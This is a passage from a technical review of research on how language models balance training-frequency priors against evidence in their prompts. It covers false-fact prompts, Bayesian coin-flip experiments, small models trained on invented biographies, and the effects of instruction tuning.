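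The wording of the task had a larger effect than popularity. When the instructions told them to use only the document, all five models followed the false statement every time on 100 of the questions. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it in 6 to 12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that contradictions seriously impaired performance on tasks that depended on knowledge but had little effect on tasks that required little or none. Results from one type of question answering may therefore not apply to another.

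When Jeripity Venkata entered page views and edits into the same analysis, only page views predicted whether a model resisted the false statement. This supports an effect of training frequency, but it is weak evidence against an effect of consistency. The edit count covers everything on an entry, so frequent changes to a politician's list of offices would make the name of the politician's father look unstable. Most of the questions were also about stable facts that texts seldom disagree on, such as who directed a film. Counting contradictory statements of the same fact in an open training corpus would measure consistency more directly.

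## Coin flips: observations in the prompt against a learned bias

Coin flips let researchers check whether a model changes its prediction by the right amount as well as in the right direction. If a prompt lists twenty flips and fifteen are heads, probability theory makes it easy to calculate the best forecast for the next flip, given a prior belief about the coin. By contrast, nobody can calculate how far one false sentence about a country's capital should shift the prediction of a model that has learned the correct answer.

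### A prior made of counts

*Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) describes a language model as a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any observations, and revises it by Bayes' rule. In this account, the prior comes from training and the observations come from the prompt.

For a coin, let θ be the unknown chance of heads. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

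θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1).

If n flips then produce h heads, the probability of that sequence is θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives

θ^(a+h−1) (1 − θ)^(b+n−h−1).

This is another beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + n − h in place of b. The mean of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so the predicted chance of heads on the next flip is

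P(heads) = (a + h) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore works like a set of earlier flips, with a heads and b tails. Before seeing any evidence, the learner predicts heads with probability a/(a + b), and a larger sum a + b makes that prediction harder to change.

Suppose two forecasters both expect heads 75% of the time, one with a = 3 and b = 1, the other with a = 300 and b = 100. If every flip comes up tails, the first forecaster favours tails after 3 flips and the second after 201. If a quarter of the flips are heads, the first forecaster's probability of heads falls to 50% after 4 flips and the second's after 400. After 20 flips with 5 heads, the first forecaster gives heads a 33% chance and the second 73%.

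Dalal and Misra use the same arithmetic to explain how quickly a model adopts an unfamiliar label from examples. With prior counts of 0.3 for the usual label and 0.01 for the new one, one example cuts the usual label's probability from 0.97 to 0.23. With counts of 3 and 0.1, it takes three examples to make the two labels about equally likely. They suggest that larger models adapt faster because training spreads their knowledge over more labels, which leaves smaller counts for any two of them.

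These counts are illustrative and were not estimated from a model. The account can therefore fit a model that follows its prompt, using small counts, or one that resists it, using large counts. Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the larger ones resisted false statements more in the capitals test, so the account would need larger counts for them. It makes a real prediction only if someone measures the prior separately.

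### A preference for heads

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) first measures what models predict before they see any flips. The tests covered base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-2, Phi, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OLMoE families, and used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights to study the effect of size. Each model continued 50 variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The researchers compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to one.

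Every model favoured heads, and the base models generally gave it a probability of 60 to 80%. The researchers note that some models have a single token for "heads" but split "tails" into two, probably because "tails" is rarer in the training text. If so, training frequency explains at least part of the preference, although the study did not count how often either word appears in a corpus.

When the prompt included the sentence "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", the base models kept their original preference whatever the percentage. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated percentage somewhat better, mainly when it was 0 or 100.

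Showing the models example flips worked much better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, but even a hundred did not make them fully match the coin's probabilities. Size made little difference in the Pythia models, and the largest was often slightly worse than the smaller ones at using the examples.

### Recent flips count for more

Gupta and colleagues then gave the models a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25% halfway through. The beta-binomial rule adapts slowly to such a change because it gives old and new flips equal weight. The models adapted faster. To describe this, the researchers multiplied both counts by a number γ before adding each new flip:

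a ← γa + 1 after heads, or γa after tails

b ← γb + 1 after tails, or γb after heads.

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary rule, but the best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model. As the flips continue, a + b approaches 1/(1 − γ), so the model's evidence can never count for more than that many flips.

| | Best-fitting γ | Limit on a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
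| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

This discount is large, though the researchers call it slight. However many flips Llama-3.1-8B reads, its prediction rests on the equivalent of about eight. These values are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that most departures from the Bayesian answer come from poor priors and not from faulty updating. With γ at 0.88, the prior keeps about three millionths of its weight after 100 flips. Any remaining error more likely comes from the discounting, which makes the prediction depend heavily on the last few flips.

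Discounting older flips would be sensible if the coin might change, and in this test it did. For a fixed coin, a Bayesian would ignore the order of the flips. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a theorem that if a series of predictions doesn't depend on the order of the observations, then some prior over a hidden quantity would produce it. Predictions that favour recent flips don't meet that condition.

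*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, from coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75% of the time. It compared their predictions with (1 + h)/(2 + n), the rule for a = b = 1. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%.

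The smaller models' predictions could still be Bayesian, because a strong prior centred on 50% would also keep them close to 50%. The overshooting is harder to explain this way, because the rule always gives a value between the prior prediction a/(a + b) and the observed share h/n. No single choice of a and b can therefore push predictions well above 75% for one coin and well below 25% for another.

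### Equal predictions, unequal weight

All these tests compare a model's predictions with the correct ones, but a prediction does not show how much evidence it is based on. The rule with a = b = 1 predicts heads with a probability of 0.5 both after one head in two flips and after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion weights. The prompts stated that the coin's chance of heads was fixed, so the models had no reason to discount old flips. The researchers led the models to a prediction in several ways. Some prompts listed flips in order, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. Others reported a rate from a source of stated reliability, or told the model to assume one. In two further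 conditions, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers directly.

They measured the prediction either as the probability the model gave to heads as the next outcome in the text or as its answer to a question about the coin. Then they added the same sixteen new flips, 4 or 12 of them heads, and measured the prediction again.

To express the strength of the earlier evidence in flips, they fitted

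p = c + uπ + vκ,

where p is the final prediction, π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ is the share in the new flips. The slope u shows how much of the old evidence still counts, and v how much the new evidence does. With m new flips, the weight of the old evidence is

w = m · u/v.

Under the beta-binomial rule, u is n/(a + b + n + m) and v is m/(a + b + n + m), so w equals n. A record of 64 flips should therefore have a weight of 64 flips whatever the prior, and so should its summary. The table shows the actual weights of the record and the summary when the question was about the chance of heads on the next toss.

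| | Record of 64 flips | Summary of 64 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Most of the weights are far below 64, which means sixteen new flips override too much of the old evidence in these models. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

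In six of the models, the researchers also selected records and summaries that had led to almost the same prediction. In four of these models, the sixteen new flips then moved the prediction 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B the shift was about the same after either. Different weights don't fully explain these results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the summary and the record had nearly equal weights, but the model's answers responded more strongly to both old and new evidence when the old evidence was a summary.

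The weight Qwen3-32B gave the summary also depended on the wording of the question. It was 128 when the model was asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and 42 with the other wording, although a Bayesian would answer both questions from the same belief.

Even the strength of the prior depended on how the researchers measured it. With no earlier flips in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the next 100 tosses changed as slowly as if it were based on 887 flips, while its prediction of the next outcome in the text changed as if it were based on 14. So it is misleading to speak of a single learned prior whose strength a prompt has to overcome.

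The same contrast may explain why the base models in the 2025 study ignored a stated percentage, since Gupta and colleagues measured only the next outcome. In Llama-3.1-8B, a stated rate had almost no influence on the next outcome (a slope of 0.01) but almost completely determined the answer to the question about 100 tosses (0.99). A record of 64 flips strongly influenced the next outcome (0.74) but had almost no influence on the answer about 100 tosses (0.02).

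### Re-reading instead of counting

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the answer again for each prediction from the text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. Under this account, the weight of earlier evidence depends on what the model recovers from that text.

They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 flips of a 64-flip record from everything that came after the record. The model had processed the last 16 flips with all the earlier ones in view, so a running count stored there would still have been available. But the prediction's dependence on the record fell to 34% of its original level, and the record's weight fell to 29%. In Qwen3.8-27B, they copied the internal numbers from the end of a 64-flip record into the end of an 8-flip record. The short record still carried the weight of only about 2 flips, compared with 21 for the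 long one.

The best support comes from tests in which models reasoned in writing before they answered. Three Qwen models wrote down the numbers of heads and tails, added the new flips and calculated the answer from the total. With these written counts, 64 flips were worth 58 to 67, whether the prompt contained the record or the summary. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, its answer matched the miscount in 179 of 183 cases.

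The proposal fits some models better than others. The researchers also steered predictions by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activity at the end of a record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, sixteen new flips largely erased the resulting change, but unrelated text of the same length did not. This is what one would expect if no evidence in the text supported the change. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change lasted at least as long as the effect of real flips. Three quarters of that model's layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending to the text itself, so the model may retain something that the other two do not. The hiding test used only one model, and it reduced the prediction and its weight together, so it can't rule out that the weight is stored separately.

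Some of the newest commercial models come much closer to the rule. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 flips a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary, even with its reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave them about their full weight as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. The companies do not publish how these models work, so outsiders can't tell whether the models keep a count or compute one when asked.

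When the nine open models answer directly, the Bayesian account describes the direction of the change better than its size. The models move towards the evidence, but no single pair of numbers a and b fits their behaviour across questions and forms of evidence. Studies with other tasks give similar results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models come closer to Bayes' theorem, while Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, find that language models still generally violate it.

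### Frequency effects without rote memorisation

An effect of training frequency does not prove that a model is repeating something it memorised. For example, training produced the bias towards heads, but a particular random sequence of 100 flips almost certainly never appeared in the training data. If the bias gradually fades as those flips are added to the prompt, the model can't be repeating a stored answer.

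McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, make the argument in general form. By Bayes' rule, the output that is most probable given an input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how probable the output is in general. When the input leaves some doubt, a sensible predictor leans towards the more common output. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Each message has only one correct solution, so the difference comes from the model's uncertainty about how to decode it.

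A learner with a prior can even contradict its prompt. If training has made one answer 100 times as probable as another, and the prompt favours the rarer answer by 20 to 1, Bayes' rule still favours the common answer by 5 to 1. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyses errors of this kind by treating corpus counts as the prior. By the same reasoning, a model that has read about Warsaw in thousands of documents has reason to discount one sentence about London. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) explains that an ideal learner should also rely on what followed a particular context if it has seen that context often, and borrow from other contexts if it has not.

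Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found something resembling such a prior inside models. A transformer's last step turns a list of numbers into a score for every token, and in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, one direction in that list raises each token's score according to its frequency in a training corpus. This lets them write the model's prediction for a token t as

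P(t | context) ∝ F(t)^λ × L(t),

where F is the token's corpus frequency, L is the contribution of the context and λ is the strength of the frequency term. Any prediction can be split in this way, so the formula alone is not evidence of a prior. The evidence is that λ fell as models read further into a coherent passage, stayed high when the words were shuffled, and jumped when the passage switched to another topic.

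Reducing λ by 35% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also removed about 14% of the errors on a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, the model had left the host of a party out of its count because a comma was slightly more probable than the word "invited", which would have led to the right answer.

In textbook Bayesian inference, the prior's weight, λ, is always 1, even when strong evidence outweighs the prior. But these models reduce that weight, and in long passages Llama-3.1-70B even reversed the prior, favouring rare words over common ones. Liu and colleagues therefore call the process tempered Bayesian inference.

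The argument from priors shows only that frequency effects are compatible with inference. Simple retrieval that works more reliably for common facts would produce the same correlation. But inference, unlike simple retrieval, predicts that a prior with larger counts should take proportionally more observations to overturn. None of the coin-flip studies can test this, because none varied training frequency. An experimenter could test it by training models on different numbers of coin flips and measuring how many flips in the prompt it takes to change each model's prediction.

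Nor do Bayesian outputs establish that a model performs a Bayesian computation. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models calculate the two factors, and Gupta and colleagues make a similar disclaimer. A very simple mechanism could produce the same numbers. Suppose that attention gives a weight of 1 to every earlier flip and a weight of k to some fixed position that contributes a chance of heads q. Because attention weights are rescaled to add up to one, the average is

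(kq + h) / (k + n).

This is the beta-binomial rule with a = kq and b = k(1 − q), but nothing in the mechanism represents uncertainty about the coin. The mechanism would fail if the prompt gave the counts as numerals, because it would have no flips to average.

Tests therefore have to go beyond the average accuracy of predictions, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also argues. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) adds that tests on ordinary language can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts, because nobody knows the correct probabilities. For coin flips, the correct probabilities are known. Replacing a record of flips with its summary is a good further test, because it changes the text but not the evidence. Most of the open models failed this test when they answered directly. They were still inferring something from the prompt, as a forecaster does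 from ten days of weather, because no single flip shows the chance of heads.

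## Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. This let them control how many times a model saw a fact during training, which none of the experiments described so far did. Common and rare names in these biographies differ only in how often they appear, so the results are causal evidence about training frequency. The results also show that a model's tendency to follow its prompt depends on the text it was trained on.

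### Fifty thousand people with four facts each

Each invented person has a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. Kim and colleagues drew the cities and universities from lists of 200 and the fields from a list of 100. They worded each fact in seven ways: five for the training text, one for the test prompts, and one for an unfinished test sentence such as "Annika Klara Wickizer's story started on". A model therefore can't pass the tests by repeating a training sentence.

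They trained a transformer with 8 layers on 50,000 of these people and kept another 50,000 out of the training data. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model three tests, each on 200 randomly chosen people:

- Recall: the model completes a sentence about a person from the training data, with no other information in the prompt.
- Reading: the prompt contains a paragraph about a person the model has never seen, along with paragraphs about two other unseen people.
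- Conflict: the prompt contains a paragraph about a person from the training data, but with false values in place of the true ones.

The conflict test works like the capitals test.

### Repetition inside training documents

In the simplest version of the training data, each document had one paragraph about one person, so no fact appeared twice in a document. The model learned to recall facts but not to read them from a prompt, so it gave the memorised answer in the conflict test.

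A transformer's design allows it to copy from its prompt but does not ensure that it will. In these documents, a person's birth date never appeared before the point where the model had to predict it, so looking back at earlier text could not help.

The next version put six paragraphs in each document, two for each of three people, in different wordings and in random order. The first time a birth date appears, the model has to recall it from its weights, but the second time it can also copy it from the earlier paragraph. Because each document mixes three people, repeating the last date would often be wrong. The model now learned both to read dates from the document and to recall them from its weights, and it learned to read them first.

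When the prompt contradicted the training data, this model consistently followed the prompt, even though it gave the correct next token an average probability of 0.998 when the prompt contained no paragraph. Strong memorization is therefore not enough to keep a model from following a false statement in its prompt.

Kim and colleagues suggest that reading develops first because one general copying procedure works for every person, whereas recall also requires the model to store each person's facts, 200,000 in all. Research on ordinary text supports the idea that copying depends on repetition. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models on web text and varied the share of passages with repeated word pairs. Models developed stronger induction heads with more repetition, and none formed when only 30%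 of passages contained a repeated pair.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, compared repetition within a training sequence with repetition across sequences. Their small transformers had to find a symbol earlier in a sequence and output the symbol paired with it. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made the skill appear up to four times sooner, while using a few symbols in many different sequences made it appear up to twice as soon.

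However, the models learned a shortcut when sequences contained too much repetition. When the relevant pair appears several times, a model can often be right by choosing the most frequent answer in the sequence, without checking what it was paired with. A language model that had learned a similar shortcut would be strongly affected by prompt frequency. This might help explain why a second copy of a false capital changed so many of Pythia's answers, although the symbol task is far simpler than ordinary text.

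Repetition within training documents is a training statistic, separate from prompt frequency. Kim and colleagues changed the training documents, while the conflict prompts always stated each false value once. The two models responded differently to the same prompts because of their training. Even when a model takes its answer from the prompt, its tendency to do so comes from training.

### One false statement in a hundred

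The model trained on repeated paragraphs behaved unlike Pythia, which often gave the memorised answer for well-known countries. Kim and colleagues suspected that the training text was too clean. Real documents contain typing errors and outdated claims, so a model trained on them may learn not to treat all text as reliable.

They replaced 1% of the values in each person's first paragraph with random ones and left the second paragraph correct. The first paragraphs in a document contain twelve values, so the chance that at least one is false is

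1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11,

or about one document in nine.

This small change altered the outcome of conflicts. Early in training, the model still followed the prompt, but as its recall improved, it shifted towards the memorised answer. The shift came sooner when 5 or 10% of the values were false.

The likely reason is that, with errors in the first paragraph, copying from it gives the right answer for the second at most 99% of the time, while recalling a well-learned fact always gives the right answer. In the clean documents, the first paragraph never contradicted a fact the model had learned, so training did not favor either memory or copying in a conflict.

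That makes favoring memory over the prompt sensible for this training data, in which the invented people's facts never change. It would work less well for facts that do change, such as who leads a country, because the newer text is often right and the model's memory wrong.

The errors also caused the model to lose much of its ability to read about new people as it came to rely on memory. Its accuracy on the reading test was only 31.5% at the end of training. Each prompt described three people, so copying the right kind of value from a random one would have scored about 33%.

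The model's attention changed in the same period. Early in training, just before answering a question about an unseen person, it attended mostly to the answer in the prompt. Later it attended more to the person's name in the question, although it had learned nothing about that person. Kim and colleagues propose that the copying mechanism deteriorated because the model rarely needed it. Their training method also steadily shrinks weights, which could erase a mechanism that training no longer reinforces. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by intervening on the attention.

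### Common and rare people

Up to this point, everyone had appeared equally often. Kim and colleagues then made some people much more common than others, using a Zipfian distribution in which the person of rank r has the probability

P(r) = r^(−α) / Σₖ k^(−α).

The sum runs over all 50,000 people, and a larger α makes the distribution more skewed. With α = 1, as in the main experiment, the formula gives the most common 5% of people about three quarters of all appearances and the rarest 5% less than half a percent. On average, a person in the common group appears about 160 times as often as one in the rare group.

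The skewed distribution preserved much of the model's ability to read about new people. The table shows accuracy on the reading test at the end of training.

| False values in first paragraphs | Everyone equally common | Zipfian distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With a skewed distribution, some people appear too rarely for the model to remember them, so copying stays useful throughout training. Skewed class frequencies have a similar benefit when small transformers learn to label images.

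Training frequency also affected how the model resolved conflicts between the prompt and what it had memorised. During training, the model shifted towards memorised answers for the 5% of people who appeared most often in the training data, while it continued to give the prompt's answers more often for the rarest 5%. Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern for countries, but only as a correlation.

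In the capitals test, a model may follow the prompt about a rare country only because it never learned the capital. The result also helps with this problem. For the rare people, the model's recall accuracy was higher than the share of conflicts in which it gave the memorised answer, so it had sometimes learned the right answer and still gave the one in the prompt. Training frequency therefore seems to affect which answer a model gives in a conflict, as well as whether it has learned the right answer.

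But a skewed distribution without errors did not produce this effect. Kim and colleagues grouped the facts by the probability the model gave to the correct answer when the prompt contained no paragraph, and fitted a line relating this probability to the share of memorised answers in conflicts. With 1% errors, the slope was 0.334, so the share rose by about 33 percentage points as the probability went from 0 to 1. Without errors, the slope was 0.018, a rise of about 2 points.

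Frequent exposure strengthened the model's memory whether or not the training text contained errors, but the stronger memory made little difference in conflicts with the prompt unless the training text had sometimes been wrong. Even with errors, the increase was 33 points, far short of the model always answering from memory when it had learned a fact well.

The error rate in first paragraphs was 1% for everybody, so common people also had many more false statements about them. The model may have learned a general rule to trust strong memories, or it may have learned separately about each common person that earlier paragraphs can be wrong. Leaving the errors out for half of the common people would distinguish these explanations, because a model that learned the general rule should resist false statements about both halves equally.

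These experiments vary only the training, so they do not show whether training frequency matters more than prompt frequency. The models would be well suited to a direct comparison. Researchers could repeat the false paragraph in the prompt and measure how many copies it takes to override a fact that appeared ten, a hundred or a thousand times in training. Each training run took only four to six hours on a single graphics processor, so the comparison would need little compute.

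### Exposures before a model can recall anything

The models needed many exposures to learn to recall facts at all. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of people from 50,000 to 100,000 or 200,000 without training for longer, recall never developed, and the models learned only to read from the prompt.

With 50,000 people, each person would appear in about 120 documents if every training sequence held one document. With 100,000 people, each would appear in about 60, and the model trained on this larger set didn't learn the facts at all.

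*How do language models learn facts?*, which used similar biographies, offers a likely explanation. It found that models learn in three phases. A model first learns which answers are common overall, such as which universities people attend. Its performance then plateaus because it can't yet connect the answers to individuals. It learns facts about particular people only after this plateau. The plateau's length grows almost in proportion to the number of people, so the models trained on 100,000 and 200,000 people may never have got past it.

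During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns it needs to retrieve facts using a person's name. To test the importance of this step, the researchers trained a new model using attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau.

Exposures during the plateau help build the retrieval mechanism but leave little lasting knowledge of the individual. The same number of exposures later in training can leave much more, so the number of exposures alone imperfectly predicts how well a model will know a fact.

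A skewed distribution shortens the plateau, because the model can develop the mechanism using a small group of people who appear often. It then slows the rest of the learning, because the other people rarely appear. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Starting with a subset of the people and switching to the whole population later worked even better.

Too much skew also caused problems for Kim and colleagues, whose model failed to develop recall with α = 2. This may be weak evidence about the model, however, because the formula gives the person in the middle of the ranking only about one appearance in a billion. If the researchers chose the 200 test people evenly from the whole population, most questions were about people the model had never encountered. With α = 0.5, the distribution was too even to preserve reading.

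Later training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. In *How do language models learn facts?*, further training on new people quickly damaged the model's memory of the old ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people reduced how much the model eventually forgot but did not prevent the initial drop. A model may therefore remember two facts unequally well, even if they appear equally often in the corpus, when one appears mostly early in training and the other mostly late.

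### Pythia and OLMo during training

Kim and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training to see whether larger models develop these abilities in the same order. They used real countries' capitals to test recall and conflicts between the prompt and memory, and 100 invented countries to test reading from the prompt. Pythia learned to read from the prompt before it could recall capitals. When the prompt and memory conflicted, it tended to answer from the prompt earlier in training and from memory later. OLMo-7B showed a similar pattern.

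Part of this order is unavoidable, since a model can't give a memorised answer before it has memorised one. Pythia's later behaviour is more informative. It relied less on the prompt once it had memorised the capitals, which the small model did only when its training data contained errors. Pythia also remained good at using the prompt to answer questions about invented countries, as the small model did when some people were much more common than others in its training data. Web text contains repetition, errors and a skewed distribution, so both findings fit the explanation. They don't prove it, because nobody trained a version of Pythia on text without those features.

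By the end of training, larger Pythia models also gave the memorised answer more often than smaller ones, and the 6.9B model gave it 86.8% of the time. The later replication of the capitals test found only 34% for the same model, which may be because the two tests used different countries and prompt formats.

### Instruction tuning can change the preference

Training after the main phase can reverse a model's preference. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B further on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses, and then repeated the conflict test.

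| | Memorised answers | Prompt answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, before | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, after | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B, before | 55.1% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-7B, after | 21.4% | 71.6% |

Other experiments found shifts in different directions. The opposite shift in *Rewired or Gated?* was also large. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompt answers after a short false statement fell from 67.5% to 26.3%. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models rely more on the prompt early in instruction tuning but less as it continues. They saw this with several datasets, including Tulu, and several model families, including Pythia. Comparing a model before and after tuning could therefore show an increase or a decrease in reliance on the prompt, depending on when the tuning stopped.

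*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2026) reports that models rely more on supplied text, and less on stored knowledge, if their tuning examples include such text. Tuning on a mixture of examples with and without supporting passages could therefore make a model rely more on either one.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the data directly by training their small models for another 500 steps on biographies of 1,000 people. A model that had originally learned from text with errors gave fewer memorised answers after extra training on error-free text. A model that had learned from error-free text gave more memorised answers after training on text with errors, especially for facts it had learned well, and the effect grew with the error rate. So a fairly small amount of later training can change how a model treats conflicts in either direction.

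Tuning can also affect which passages a model uses. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) measured this at several stages of tuning in Llama and OLMo models. Training on example responses made the models more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and worded like the question. In Llama-3.2-1B, later training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses largely removed these tendencies.

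The same stage strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's tendency to use similarly worded passages. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the tuning data, because the preferred responses given to the larger model resembled the questions more than the rejected ones did. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. But the preference for similar wording may help explain why several wordings of a false answer were more persuasive than exact copies in the question-answering experiments.

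### Longer training passages

The length of the passages a model is trained on may also affect what it memorises. Suppose a book mentions a character's birthplace eight times, once in every 512 tokens. If the developers cut the book into passages of 512 tokens, the model has to predict the birthplace eight times without an earlier mention to copy. If they use passages of 4,096 tokens, it has to do so only once. The training frequency is eight in both cases, but the longer passages give the model much less practice at recalling the fact.

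*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) calls the general idea the Information Abundance Paradox. When the training context contains useful information, a model can make good predictions by using it directly, so training puts less pressure on the model to store that information in its weights. The model may then do worse when the information is missing or misleading.

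They express part of the argument mathematically. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must contain for the model to keep its error at or below ρ when it can see k tokens. For a longer context m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model with more text can always ignore the extra part. The inequality shows that a longer context never increases the amount a model needs to store, and may reduce it. It does not show that a model trained in the usual way will actually store less.

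Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the passage length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without supporting text rose with passage length up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell. In a control with equally long sequences but no access to distant text, both the rise and the fall disappeared.

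This is weaker evidence about memorised facts than it appears, because the test questions were short. The researchers found signs that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test items. Models trained on long passages may therefore do worse partly because short questions look less like their training text.

The fine-tuning experiment is more direct because it held the number of documents constant. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to answer questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the same field as the question. Models trained with more same-field documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or there were none.

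In some of the smaller Qwen3 models, the researchers trained only the attention or only the MLPs. The models with only the attention trained made better use of helpful documents but were more easily misled by false ones, while those with only the MLPs trained did better without documents. This fits the rough distinction that attention draws on information in the prompt and MLPs store facts learned in training.

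In small models trained on artificial tasks, adding examples to the context made the models more dependent on those examples for simple operations on bits and strings. It had no such effect for arithmetic with remainders, and almost none for a cipher that shifts letters through the alphabet. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models become dependent when using the examples is easier than learning the rule. In support of this, they found that the average size of the gradients during training, their rough measure of a solution's complexity, fell with more examples only in the bit and string tasks.

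## Small transformers that learn labels in training or read them from the prompt

The biography experiments belong to a line of research that began in 2022, when a team mostly from DeepMind asked why language models can learn from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so. The researchers suspected that the statistics of ordinary text were responsible, and tested this by training small transformers to label images of handwritten characters.

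### Labelling handwritten characters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character was a class with its own number as a label. A transformer with about 830,000 weights received eight images, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth image, the query.

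Each character kept the same label throughout training. If the query's character also appeared among the eight examples, the model could either recall the label or copy it from a matching example. Both methods gave the same answer, so the researchers needed separate tests to tell which one a model had learned.

The in-context test used two characters that the model had never seen, with four examples of each. The researchers randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1, so the weights could not supply the answer. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but none of the examples showed the query's character, so the model could not copy the answer from them.

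For the in-context test, the researchers compared only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1, so random guessing would be right half the time. A model could pass even if it gave most of its probability to a third label, so the test shows whether a model can use the examples, but not whether it would when choosing among all the labels. The in-weights test counted every label, and chance accuracy was usually 1 in 1,600.

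### Clustered examples and skewed classes

Words in ordinary text are bursty, meaning they cluster. A surname that is rare overall may occur ten times on one page. In the bursty training sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples. Another character also appeared three times, so that the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. The remaining sequences used randomly chosen images.

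A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. Burstiness is a property of the training data, like the repeated paragraphs in the biographies, and the researchers did not vary prompt frequency in the tests. Aoyama and colleagues describe burstiness in text more precisely, by how often a pair of tokens repeats and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

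Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had a similar effect. The lower frequency of each class doesn't fully explain this, because the model with 1,600 classes learned labels more slowly even at the same number of exposures per class. In-context learning also improved when the drawings of a character varied more, and when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one.

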